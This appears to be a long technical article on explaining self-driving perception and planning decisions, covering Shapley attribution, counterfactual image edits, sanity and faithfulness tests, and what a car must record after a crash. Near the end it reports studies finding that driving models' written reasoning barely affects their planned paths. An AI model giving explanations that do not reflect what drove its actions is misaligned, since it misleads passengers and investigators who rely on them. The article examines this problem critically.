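Three classes can enter in six orders. The light adds 0.30 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.50 when only the car comes before it, 0.35 when only the road does, and 0.55 in the two orders where it comes last. Its average contribution is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.55) / 6 = 0.425.

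| Class | Added to an empty picture | Removed from the full scene | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Car | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Road | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

The three columns differ because part of the score depends on pairs of classes. The light alone adds 0.30 and the car alone adds 0.20, but together they add 0.70, so 0.20 of the gain needs both. The road adds 0.05 jointly with the light and 0.05 with the car, which brings the joint gains to 0.30. Hiding a class removes every joint gain it contributes to, so the removal column counts each joint gain twice and its total is 0.30 too high. The first column leaves the joint gains out, so its total is 0.30 too low. The Shapley value splits each joint gain equally between its two classes, which gives the light 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.425.

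The traffic light's share is 53%, the car ahead's is 41% and the road's is 6%, which just about supports "mostly the traffic light, partly the car ahead". But an investigator can't tell from these shares whether the self-driving car would have braked without the light. If it brakes whenever the score is above 0.5, it would have driven on without the light, when the score is 0.35, or without the car ahead, when it is 0.45. The investigator needs the table of scores to see that both were necessary.

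Shapley shares can also have the wrong sign for a particular scene, because the car never saw most of the images that go into the average. Suppose an empty picture scores 0 for "brake", a billboard with a red logo scores 0.40 on its own, a red light scores 0.80 on its own, and the two together score 0.70. Adding the billboard first raises the score by 0.40, and adding it after the light lowers the score by 0.10, so its share is the average, +0.15. But in the real scene, which contained both, the billboard made braking slightly less likely.

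Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call such a feature a contextual distractor. In one experiment with image classifiers, they put a red marker on every training picture of a dog and on some of the cats, then explained the score for "cat". They found that Shapley values often gave distractors more credit than the least core did. The least core, another rule from game theory, divides credit to keep any group of features from getting much less than its own score would justify. With only two features, as in the billboard example, the two rules give the same credit to each feature.

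Testing every combination also takes a lot of computation. Three classes require eight runs of the network, the 19 classes of Cityscapes would require 524,288, and 40 separate objects would require more than a trillion. Researchers therefore sample some of the combinations or use a shortcut based on gradients.

### What takes the place of a missing object

The grey paint in the example was the baseline, and a different baseline gives different shares for the same network and scene. If the analyst turns the light green instead of painting over it, the four scores with the red light stay the same, but the other four fall because a green light is evidence against braking. Those four become 0.02 with neither car nor road, 0.10 with the car, 0.02 with the road and 0.15 with both. The amount to share is now 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, and the Shapley values are 0.565 for the light, 0.265 for the car and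 0.05 for the road. The light's share rises from 53 to 64 percent, and the car's falls from 41 to 30 percent.

Each answer is correct for a different question. The green baseline suits someone who asks why the car braked instead of driving through the junction, which is probably what a passenger means. The grey baseline suits someone who asks what difference it made that the car could see the light at all. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. The road has no good baseline, since every street scene contains a road.

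In practice, too, the explanation depends somewhat on how objects are hidden. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Understanding what Vision-Language Models See in Traffic*, uses a method called PixelSHAP to apply Shapley values to individual traffic objects. It works on vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. PixelSHAP finds the objects by segmentation, hides different groups of them and measures how much the answer changes. It needs no access to the model's internals, and it gives two cars in the same scene separate values. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) compared ways of hiding an object and found that covering its bounding box while avoiding overlap with other objects did best on most measures.

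### Forty blobs and a bar chart

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, wanted the names of objects to be part of the calculation from the start. The network they explained is an image classifier that takes one street photograph and scores four actions: forward, brake, turn left and turn right. It learned from BDD-OIA, a collection of 20,000 street scenes in which labels show which actions were possible. Their explanation has five steps:

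1. An encoder turns the photograph into 40 "blobs". Each is an ellipse with a position, size, shape and angle, plus a string of numbers that describes what it looks like. The blobs belong to BlobGAN, an image generator that the team trained for about 20 days on unlabelled street scenes.
2. The team gives each blob a name, such as "traffic light" or "car", by checking which labelled objects its pixels overlap. They add directions such as "front" and "left" by hand.
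3. The generator redraws the scene from the blobs, and the driving network scores the redrawn scene.
4. The software traces the score back through the driving network to the pixels, and from there through the generator to the blobs.
5. A bar chart shows the share of each named blob, next to a heatmap for each one.

For the fourth step they used the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule to games with infinitely many tiny players. The picture fades in gradually from the baseline, and the software records how strongly the score responds to each feature on the way:

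φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f(μ(t))/∂xᵢ dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the real scene, x̄ᵢ is its baseline value, f is the score for the decision, and μ(t) is the partly completed picture at stage t. In the original version, all features fade in at the same rate, so μ(t) follows a straight path. This is the same calculation as Integrated Gradients, one of the methods Hoyer and colleagues tried on their digits.

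Shi and colleagues replaced the straight path with one that follows the objects. At each stage, the software calculates log(1 + s) · |∂f/∂x| for every pixel still at its baseline value, where s measures how firmly the pixel belongs to a blob and |∂f/∂x| is the strength of its gradient. It then sets the pixels with the lowest results to their real values. In effect, each object fills in from its edges towards its middle, and the pixels with the most influence change last. To calculate the shares of the blobs themselves, the software uses the same rule without the log(1 + s) factor.

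They write that the path ideally shouldn't affect the result, and they attribute its effect to approximations in the computation. This is true of the total, but the path can change each object's share even when the computation is exact. Suppose the score is l × c, where the light l and the car c both go from 0 to 1. If they fade in together, each gets 0.5. If the light fades in first, it gets 0, because the score stays at zero until the car begins to appear, and the car gets 1.

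A path that adds the most influential features last therefore tends to credit them with the joint gains. In the "brake" example, the light gets 0.55 if it enters after the road and the car, but 0.35 if it enters between them. The new path may well produce cleaner heatmaps, but they would be cleaner partly because of a choice about which features get the shared credit.

The bar charts can still be useful. In one scene where the network chose "brake", the chart attributed the decision to cars in three directions, which would have been hard to tell from the heatmap. In another, the network chose "forward" and the chart pointed to a green reflection on a building. Shi and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken the reflection for a green traffic light. To check this, they drew red circles into the views ahead across the whole validation set, and 27.6 percent of the network's decisions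 were then wrong.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, had already found the same weakness. They used software to search for ways to flip the decision of another classifier trained on BDD-OIA, and found that green gleams on the fronts of buildings could produce "move forward" and red gleams could produce "stop". Two teams found the weakness with different methods, so it is probably real. It may come from the photographs that both networks learned from.

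### How good is the evidence for the blobs?

The red circles tested the driving network directly, but they don't establish whether it responded to them as traffic lights. The encoder represented the circles with its traffic-light blob, which Shi and colleagues treat as confirmation that the driving network mistook them for traffic lights. But the blobs come from BlobGAN, a separate model, and the driving network has none. It could have reacted to the circles as brake lights, or simply to a lot of red in the middle of the picture. Blue circles of the same size would have helped to settle this, as would the error rate without any circles.

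The same gap affects every bar in the chart. If the generator redraws a cyclist as a smudge, the network is scoring the smudge. The generator also learned from one collection of street scenes, and Shi and colleagues say they don't know how well it works on scenes unlike those, which a crash is quite likely to involve. A follow-up, *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), takes the scene information from a hidden layer of the driving model itself, by multiplying the layer's feature maps by their gradients, and uses it to choose the baseline as well as the path. This ties the explanation more closely to the model, but hidden features aren't labelled with names like "traffic light".

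In their main comparison, Shi and colleagues measured how much of the attribution their method and seven others placed on the important classes, and theirs ranked first. But they counted classes as important if most of the methods highlighted them, which rewards a method for agreeing with the majority. If seven methods highlight the traffic light and one correctly highlights a green reflection on a building, the correct one gets the lowest score.

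The measure also depends on how many classes count as important, and the team settled on two. With only one, the class is often a tiny traffic light and the scores are erratic. With three or more, the classes can cover nearly the whole image (one example was car, road and sky), so almost every method scores well.

Another of their tables reports a better test. They removed the blobs nearest to the highest attribution scores, ran the network on the changed image and counted how often the decision changed. The result at least depends on what the network does. A further table covers several standard measures, some of which also remove or restore pixels. One instead compares the attribution with regions that people had marked, so it tests whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

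They also ran an online survey of 50 people from four universities. Nineteen worked on autonomous driving, and 20 had practical driving experience. The participants learned which objects had supposedly influenced a decision, then ranked the heatmaps by how well they picked out those objects. The new method came first. But the list of influential objects came from Saliency, an older attribution method that the team had applied to the blobs, so the survey shows that people saw a match between two attribution methods. Participants did not have to predict what the network would do or find a mistake in it.

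Even perfectly accurate shares would describe only one model. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compared feature attributions for driving scenes within and between two families of models and found significant disagreement. It suggests the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. If so, the explanation "mostly the traffic light" may be true of one version of a car's software but not the next, even when both brake.

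### Changing the scene until the decision flips

Counterfactual methods produce a picture instead of percentages. They look for the smallest meaningful change to the scene that would have led to a different decision. Jacob and colleagues write the search as a minimization:

D(M(G(z)), y) + λ · d(z, z₀)

G is an image generator, z is the code from which it draws a scene, and z₀ is the code for the real scene. M is the driving network, and y is the decision the analyst wants to see instead. D is large when the network's decision differs from y, d measures how far the new scene is from the real one, and λ sets how much d matters.

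The search needs the generator because searching over pixels directly produces useless explanations. Browne and Swift (2020) note in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, often invisible to people, that fool a network. An invisible pattern that turns "stop" into "forward" satisfies the equation but doesn't explain the decision. A generator that has only learned to draw street scenes is much less likely to produce such a pattern.

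In STEEX, a segmentation network first labels the scene, and the layout then stays fixed. Each class has its own appearance code, so the search can repaint the traffic lights or the cars but can't move them. The search flipped more than 99.5 percent of decisions. The analyst can also restrict it to one class. In one example, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary. When Jacob and colleagues allowed changes only to the traffic light, a green light was enough to make the driving network choose "move forward", even though a stopped car still blocked the way.

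The fixed layout is a serious restriction because the distance to the car ahead is often what matters most. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by using BlobGAN with 40 blobs, the same type of generator and number of blobs that Shi and colleagues later chose. Its search can move, restyle, add or remove objects. The analyst can limit the search to one car, whereas STEEX tends to repaint every car in the scene even if only one matters. OCTET is also designed to preserve the driving network's internal features when it redraws the real scene, so that the redrawing doesn't change the decision.

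In one scene, the network didn't choose "stop" although the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on. OCTET showed that it would have chosen "stop" if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer, or if a different vehicle had had its brake lights on. Zemni and colleagues hadn't expected the second result. In another scene, either moving a yellow car or painting a double line on the road was enough to make the network rule out going left. Neither change is "the" reason for the decision, and OCTET doesn't measure how much each one contributes to it.

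The method also works on segmentation. Zemni and colleagues took a network that labels the drivable part of the road, edited its output map by hand, and searched for a scene that would produce the edited map. The resulting pictures suggested that the network labels a lane beyond a broken white line as drivable, but not one beyond a double yellow line.

OCTET also tests whether its counterfactuals help people understand a model, which is much more demanding than surveying their preferences. The test used a classifier trained to predict whether the car could turn right, with a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left influence its answer. Forty people studied examples of its decisions, and half of them also saw the counterfactuals. All forty then predicted its decisions on new images. Those who had seen the counterfactuals were right 70 percent of the time, against 52.5 percent for the others,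 barely better than guessing. When asked what they had understood, 65 percent of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did.

This is good evidence that the counterfactuals carried information about the model. But the groups were small, 30 percent of the predictions were still wrong, and a third of the people shown evidence of the flaw didn't mention it. The experiment also doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than attribution, because no group saw an ordinary heatmap.

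### From single edits to tested rules

A counterfactual explains a decision about one photograph, so someone has to compare many counterfactuals to find a pattern. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) presents GIFT, a method that automates this. GIFT generates many counterfactuals, and a vision-language model describes what changed in each. A language model then proposes general reasons for the decisions, such as dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road or a bright dashboard. GIFT tests each reason by editing it into or out of images and measuring how the decisions change, on a scale from 0 for no effect to 100 for a perfect effect. For the classifier with the planted flaw, the three strongest reasons scored 51, 45 and 27.

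The last step is the most important because it tests a language model's guess by measuring its effect. Zablocki also reports that everyone who received GIFT's explanations found the planted flaw, against 65 percent with counterfactuals alone. This comparison slightly overstates GIFT's advantage, because OCTET's study counted anyone who used the word "left" as having found the flaw, and one of the reasons GIFT produced was "dense traffic in left lane".

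Other successors mainly produce better pictures. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, and allows changes at each step only where the driving network's gradients are strongest. It flipped every decision in two sets of driving scenes and scored 3.19 on a standard measure of realism, against 58.80 for STEEX (lower is better). Part of that difference is an artefact, because STEEX redraws the whole scene while MaskDiME leaves most of it alone. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unchanged regions can bias the measure, and that no correct answers exist to check counterfactuals against. MaskDiME also edits patches of pixels rather than objects, so a person has to work out what changed. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* presents a method called VOCCE, which also uses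 a diffusion model but edits separate objects or parts of objects.

Any image editor can change more than the analyst asked for. To avoid this, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses a driving simulator to create sets of traffic images that are identical except for one thing. This isolates the effect of that difference, but the images show simulated streets rather than real ones.

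Shi and colleagues, STEEX, OCTET and MaskDiME explain classifiers that take a single photograph and do not plan a path. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a model closer to one that would drive a real car. Their end-to-end model takes a front-camera image, the car's last four seconds of movement and the intended route, and chooses among 50 possible paths for the next five seconds. They changed only the image and ran the model again. When they turned a green light red, the chosen path changed from driving on to a full stop, and when they added a stop sign, the path became shorter. The model never drove, so nobody knows what effect such a change would have once the car's own movement altered the camera image.

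They also looked for the internal features behind these reactions, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal numbers down into simpler patterns. If a pattern became more active when a stop sign appeared, turning it up by hand should make the car brake. The effect was in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.172. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation, though Gagvani and colleagues call it moderate.

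The same study also ran 9,000 images through the model with different combinations of route and recent movement, and measured what made the internal patterns vary. The image accounted for 14 percent of the variation alone and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs. Nearly all the rest came from the route and the car's own movement. These figures describe the patterns inside one small model, not its braking decisions, but they show how much of the variation can come from outside the picture. This matters for every method that divides a decision among the objects in a picture. For example, a bar chart with bars for the traffic light, the car ahead and the road would leave out the fact that the car was already slowing down to turn.

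## How to test whether an explanation is true to the model

People, cars and traffic lights matter to a driver, and they also have sharp edges and strong colours, so almost any heatmap of a street scene highlights something sensible. Nobody can tell by looking whether the map reflects the network or only the photograph. Researchers test this by damaging the network and checking whether the map changes, or by changing the image and checking whether the network's output changes.

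### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They made heatmaps for a trained image classifier, replaced the learned numbers in its last layer with random ones, and made the heatmaps again. They repeated this one layer at a time, working back towards the first, until the network had lost everything it had learned. A heatmap that explains what a network learned should look completely different by then.

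Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and discards the negative ones at each layer, produced much the same heatmap of a bird for the scrambled network as for the trained one. It failed the test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

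The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, became random almost as soon as the scrambling began. But the outline of the bird stayed visible as several more layers were scrambled, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

Newer networks have the same problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scrambled a vision transformer completely, and one method's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals (1 means the same order of pixels, 0 means no relation). In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, scrambling only the final classifier lowered the correlation for Grad-CAM to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75, and it was 0.81 when the next block was scrambled too.

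A method that fails the randomization test would draw much the same map for a network that had learned nothing, so it is a poor tool for finding a network's faults. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of random specks score excellently because the specks differ every time.

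Binder and colleagues also found that failing the test is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Guided Backpropagation, which fails, clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. One reason is that scrambling the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the lake stays irrelevant after the scrambling, and an accurate map should stay dark there. Some networks also have bypasses that carry information around the scrambled layers. So the test is useful for raising suspicion about a method, but not for ranking the methods that pass.

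### Hiding what the map highlights

If a heatmap is faithful, hiding the pixels it marks as brightest should change the network's output more than hiding others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the two usual versions of this test. Deletion removes image patches in order from most to least important, and the network's confidence should fall quickly. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, and the confidence should rise quickly.

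Sakib and colleagues adapted both to segmentation in a benchmark published in March 2026. Their main measures take four steps:

1. Take a region and a class, and average the network's probability for that class over the region. This is the confidence, s.
2. Find the fifth of the pixels inside the region with the highest attribution scores, replace them with an average value, and run the network again. The drop inside is (s − new confidence) / s.
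3. Restore the image, do the same with the top-scored fifth of the pixels outside the region, and measure the confidence in the original region. This gives the drop outside.
4. Divide the size of the drop outside by the size of the drop inside. The result is the leakage.

Suppose a network labels a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.80. Hiding the top-scored pixels on the pedestrian lowers it to 0.44, a relative drop of 0.36/0.80 = 0.45. Hiding the top-scored pixels elsewhere lowers it to 0.72, a relative drop of 0.08/0.80 = 0.10. The leakage is the second drop divided by the first, 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. Sakib and colleagues treat a large drop from hiding pixels on the pedestrian as good and a large drop from hiding pixels elsewhere as bad.

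Four methods were tested on two collections of photographs, Pascal VOC and SBD, with three pretrained segmentation networks. The first, Seg-Grad-CAM, averages gradients, and the second, the element-wise form of Seg-XRes-CAM, uses them without averaging. The third covered one grid square of the image at a time and scored each square by how far the network's confidence fell. The fourth, Dual-Evidence Attribution, combined the element-wise gradients with the grid method.

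The table compares the two methods that the combination uses. Stability is the average correlation between an image's heatmap and the heatmap for a slightly altered copy of that image, such as one with added noise or blur.

| Measure | Photographs | Element-wise gradients | Hiding grid squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop inside (higher is better) | SBD | 0.223 | 0.453 |
| | Pascal VOC | 0.287 | 0.522 |
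| Drop outside, ignoring sign (lower is better) | SBD | 0.268 | 0.177 |
| | Pascal VOC | 0.982 | 0.249 |
| Gain from insertion (higher is better) | SBD | 0.226 | 0.097 |
| | Pascal VOC | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Stability (higher is better) | SBD | 0.978 | 0.827 |
| | Pascal VOC | 0.978 | 0.821 |

Hiding squares was the most faithful of the four methods by the deletion measure, with a drop inside about twice that of element-wise gradients. This is to be expected, because the method builds its map by covering parts of the image and measuring the fall in confidence, which is almost what the test does. Element-wise gradients were the fastest and most stable.

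The benchmark has no random control, so nobody can say whether a drop of 0.223 is good. A control is needed because random patches can matter more than the highlighted ones, as they did in Fernando and colleagues' forest experiment.

Insertion ranked the methods very differently. Seg-Grad-CAM came first on both collections, with gains of 0.281 and 0.123, while hiding squares came last. Sakib and colleagues say that insertion favours broader maps, and they advise against ranking methods by it alone. But the test restored a fifth of the region's pixels for every method, so a broad map didn't put back more of the object. The pixels whose removal most impairs the network may not be the ones that best let it recognise an object from a fraction of its pixels. If so, calling pixels "the most important" is incomplete without saying whether they are the most important to remove or to keep.

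### How the combined method works

Dual-Evidence Attribution scales both maps from 0 to 1 and combines them at each pixel:

combined = 0.65 · G · (1 + 0.35 · H) + 0.35 · H

G is the gradient score and H is the score from hiding squares. A pixel with G = 0.8 and H = 0.6 gets 0.84. It would get 0.52 if only H were 0, and 0.21 if only G were 0. The formula gives a higher score when the two methods agree, and gives more weight to gradients when they disagree.

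The combined method had a larger drop inside than element-wise gradients in all 17 runs, and a larger drop than Seg-Grad-CAM in all 15 runs that compared them. It was less faithful than hiding squares alone but much more stable. It was much slower than gradients because it still has to run the network for every square.

### Weeks for an investigator, milliseconds for a display

The squares in the benchmark were roughly 15 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so each map took about 200 runs of the network. If one run takes 50 milliseconds, a map takes about 10 seconds, and an investigator could process 100 frames from before a crash in about 17 minutes. The investigator could then repeat the test with smaller squares and different fillings. An investigator with weeks available has little reason to rely on a gradient map alone.

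A display in a moving car has to keep up with the camera, and a gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The map is also stable, so it doesn't flicker. But stability isn't evidence of faithfulness, since the output of an edge detector, which doesn't depend on the network, would also be stable. If slightly blurring the image changes which pixels the network uses, a faithful map should change too. Engineers could use a slower method in advance to check whether the gradient map is good enough for the same network and the same kind of road.

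### Leakage can be the truth

Pixels outside an object can help a network recognise it. Hoyer and colleagues' network recognised riders partly by their bicycles, which Cityscapes labels as a separate class. An accurate map for a rider would therefore highlight the bicycle, and hiding the bicycle would lower the network's confidence, but the map would score worse on the benchmark for highlighting it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that the converse can also happen. An unfaithful map can highlight only the rider while the network relies on the bicycle.

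The object's size also matters. If a pedestrian fills 5 percent of the image, the test hides 1 percent of the image inside the pedestrian's region and 19 percent outside it, even when the map gives the surroundings almost no credit. High leakage is therefore a reason to check what the map highlighted outside the object, but it isn't proof of a bad map.

Dividing by the original confidence can also inflate the benchmark's averages. The 0.982 in the table comes mostly from one network, DeepLabV3, which averaged about 2.565, against about 0.265 and 0.116 for the other two. Confidence can't fall by more than 100 percent, so an average of 2.565 means that in some photographs, hiding the surroundings raised the confidence to several times its original value. That can happen only when the original confidence is low. A rise from 0.02 to 0.20, for example, counts as 9. The network's confidence is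 also near zero for a pedestrian it missed, so the measure is least dependable in the cases crash investigators most need to ask about.

### Grey patches, thin poles and clear weather

Covering parts of a street image with flat patches makes it unlike the images the network learned from, so the network's confidence may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. The same problem affects both heatmaps made by hiding regions and tests that hide regions, so a heatmap and a test can agree even when both are wrong.

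In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) examined how the choice of patch affects explanation maps, using a network that segments floods in radar images. They varied the size and shape of the patches and filled them in five ways, including with a constant value, pieces of other images and the region's own pixels in shuffled order. Some choices produced contradictory maps, in which the same area was helpful in one and harmful in another. They also describe a known weakness of constant fillings, which can make a region look unimportant if it is already close to the filling value. For example, a grey patch on grey asphalt changes the image very little, so the test could miss the network's reliance on the road. An investigator should therefore try several fillings and distrust any finding that appears with only one.

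Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that fixed squares also miss thin objects. If a Cityscapes image 2,048 pixels wide were shrunk to the benchmark's 224 pixels, a square 15 pixels wide would cover about 137 pixels of the original width. A pole 20 pixels wide in the original would fill about a seventh of the square's width, so the pole's score would mostly reflect whatever stood beside it.

Sakib and colleagues report how much the results varied between runs, but no significance tests. The runs also reuse the same three networks, so 17 wins out of 17 is weaker evidence than it would be from 17 independent experiments. The advantage of hiding squares on the drop inside is probably real, since the gap on SBD is 0.23 and the variation between runs was under 0.03. The difference in the drop outside is much less certain, since the two methods differ by 0.09 on SBD and the variation was 0.30 for gradients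 and 0.13 for hiding squares.

Pascal VOC and SBD contain everyday photographs, not driving scenes. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably several networks detected a stop sign, mainly in a simulator. Fog and low sun reduced performance most, and it also fell with distance. They calculate that a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet. On a wet road, the network must therefore recognise the sign from about twice as far away, where it looks about half as wide. They didn't test heatmaps, but crash investigators are likely to need explanations for small, dim objects such as a distant sign in fog. Results from everyday photographs may not carry over to these cases.

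### Contributions that don't add up

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested heatmaps by checking whether the contributions add up to the score being explained, which requires no scrambling or hiding. Gradient methods fail this test, as do Score-CAM and Relevance-CAM. Removing the averaging and keeping the negative values doesn't fully solve the problem, because common components of segmentation networks, such as layers that keep only the largest value in each small window, also prevent the contributions from adding up to the score.

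A map's values can add up to the model's score without the map being faithful to the model. For example, a map that spread a score of 50 evenly over every pixel would pass this test, but it wouldn't show which pixels influenced the score.

To compare versions of their network that used 1, 3 and 25 bands of light, they examined the network's last step instead. There, each version computes a class's score at a pixel as a weighted sum of 32 feature maps, so the maps' contributions add up by construction. In the one-band version, a feature map that responded strongly to road also responded to some vegetation, which happened less in the three-band version. The 25-band version had a better IoU than the one-band version for vegetation (94 percent against 89) but a worse one for road markings (89 percent against 91), and its feature maps showed blurrier edges around the markings.

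These findings are more dependable than a comparison of heatmaps, but they cover only the end of the process. They show which feature map caused the network's error about the vegetation, but not what in the image activated that feature map. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues call the approach limited.

### Tests on pedestrians and planned paths

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran deletion tests on footage from moving cars. The study compared two explanation methods on one pedestrian detector, using 300 pedestrians from each of two datasets, PIE and JAAD. D-RISE covers random parts of the image, here 2,000 times for each map. EigenCAM needs a single run and summarises the strongest pattern in one layer, regardless of the detection target. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, averaged 0.112 for D-RISE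 and 0.350 for EigenCAM. D-RISE, the slower method, also did better on driving images, but the test may again favour it because both hide parts of the image.

The same study found that the deletion score depends on the detector's starting score as well as on the quality of the heatmap. Suppose two heatmaps are equally good, and the detector's score falls in a straight line to zero as pixels are removed. A detection that starts at 0.8 gives an area under the line of 0.40, and one that starts at 0.3 gives 0.15, so the weaker detection seems to have the better explanation. The correlation between starting score and area was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. Dividing the area by the starting score removes this effect, but Florez-Zela found that the result became unstable for weak detections, much like the benchmark's figures for low confidence.

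Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections of similar strength. For those of medium strength, D-RISE was still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD, by a statistically significant 0.034 to 0.048. An engineer who has validated an explanation method on one set of roads can't assume it works as well on another. The audit also left out every pedestrian the detector missed, because there was no detection to explain. Missed pedestrians made up 27 percent of the 6,000 candidates from PIE and 21 percent of the 6,000 from JAAD.

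Comparing two networks is harder still because deletion and insertion scores partly reflect how accurate each network is, as *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) found. Even when the software restored pixels in random order, the insertion score ranged from 21 to 71 across the paper's experiments. If a car's heatmaps score better after a software update, the explanations may be no more faithful than before.

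Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, avoided grey patches altogether. They studied PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans a car's speed and path from a road map and a list of nearby objects instead of from camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted each object from the list in turn and measured its relevance:

relevance = the larger of (change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s) and (average shift in the path / 1.5 m)

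An object counted as relevant if the result was above 1. If deleting a slow lorry raised the planned speed from 4 to 9 metres per second, the lorry's relevance was at least 2.5. The two thresholds are high because listing the same objects in a different order could change PlanT 2.0's planned speed by as much as 2.0 metres per second, even excluding the most extreme 1 percent of cases.

They then checked whether the planner's attention weights picked out the same objects. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction, but became less accurate on multi-lane roads and at intersections. It missed some objects that changed the plan and flagged others that hardly affected it. Attention in the last layer, a common choice for explanations, was the least accurate.

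Deleting objects one at a time can also miss objects that matter. If two stopped cars block the lane, one behind the other, the planner may still brake when either one is deleted, so neither counts as relevant. But the test measures what the planner does, which attention weights alone can't show.

Some driving models also write out their reasoning before they produce a path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that existing driving evaluations don't directly test whether the text explains the path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a test that replaced the model's reasoning with text calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model had camera images or the car's recent movement as input. Removing the text also changed little.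 If a model like this displayed "braking for the cyclist" to a passenger, that text would have had almost no influence on the braking.

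## What a car must record for a scene to be explained later

Nearly all of these tests need the original sensor data and the exact network that processed it, and either may be lost after a crash. The Molly problem, in which an empty car hits a girl and nobody sees it, is about this loss. The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised it as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, in which a car has to choose whom to hit. The International Telecommunication Union's report *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) examines what data the public would expect the car to have recorded.

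Balcombe (2022), who chaired the ITU group behind the problem, presented the results of a public survey. Of the respondents, 99 percent expected the car to recall the time and place of the collision, 98 percent its own speed, 96 percent whether and when it had detected Molly, and 91 percent whether it had detected her as a human. Most also expected similar recall for near misses (88 percent) and a ban on software that couldn't recall such things (73 percent).

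Balcombe gave no sample size, and the ITU invited anyone who visited its web page, *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*, to take part, so the respondents may not represent the public. Respondents also gave up nothing by saying that a car should remember more. The 73 percent figure is more informative because a ban would have drawbacks.

A simple recorder could store the time, place and speed. A record of speed and braking can't show whether the car detected Molly as a human, because that depends on a label the perception software produced.

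### What each question requires

The records that an investigator needs depend on the question:

| Question | What has to survive |
|---|---|
| Did the software detect her, and when? | Time-stamped labels and object tracks |
| What else might it have labelled her? | The probability of every class |
| Why did she get that label? | Raw sensor data, the exact network and its settings |
| Where did the software place her? | Object positions, plus the calibration of each sensor |
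| Why didn't the car brake? | Everything the planner received, including the map and the car's own speed, and the planner's version |

Calibration means the measured position and angle of each sensor on the car. If a camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, the software will misplace a pedestrian 30 metres ahead by about half a metre, which can determine whether it places them on the kerb or in the lane. The software version matters because companies update their networks, and a heatmap made with a later version explains only that version's output, even if an investigator uses the original image.

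If only the final object list survives, it has one line for each object every tenth of a second. In it, an object 31 metres ahead is labelled "pole", and the label changes to "person" at 12 metres. This shows that the software recognised Molly late. But it doesn't show whether the software had rated "person" almost as likely as "pole" all along, and nobody can make a heatmap from the list.

The list is much less useful if Molly never appears in it. A parked van may have hidden her from the cameras, or the network may have labelled her pixels "road". The network may also have detected her with a confidence just below the threshold for the list, or the tracker may have discarded her as a flicker. An engineer would fix each of these differently, and a court might judge them differently too. A single camera image could show that the van didn't hide her.

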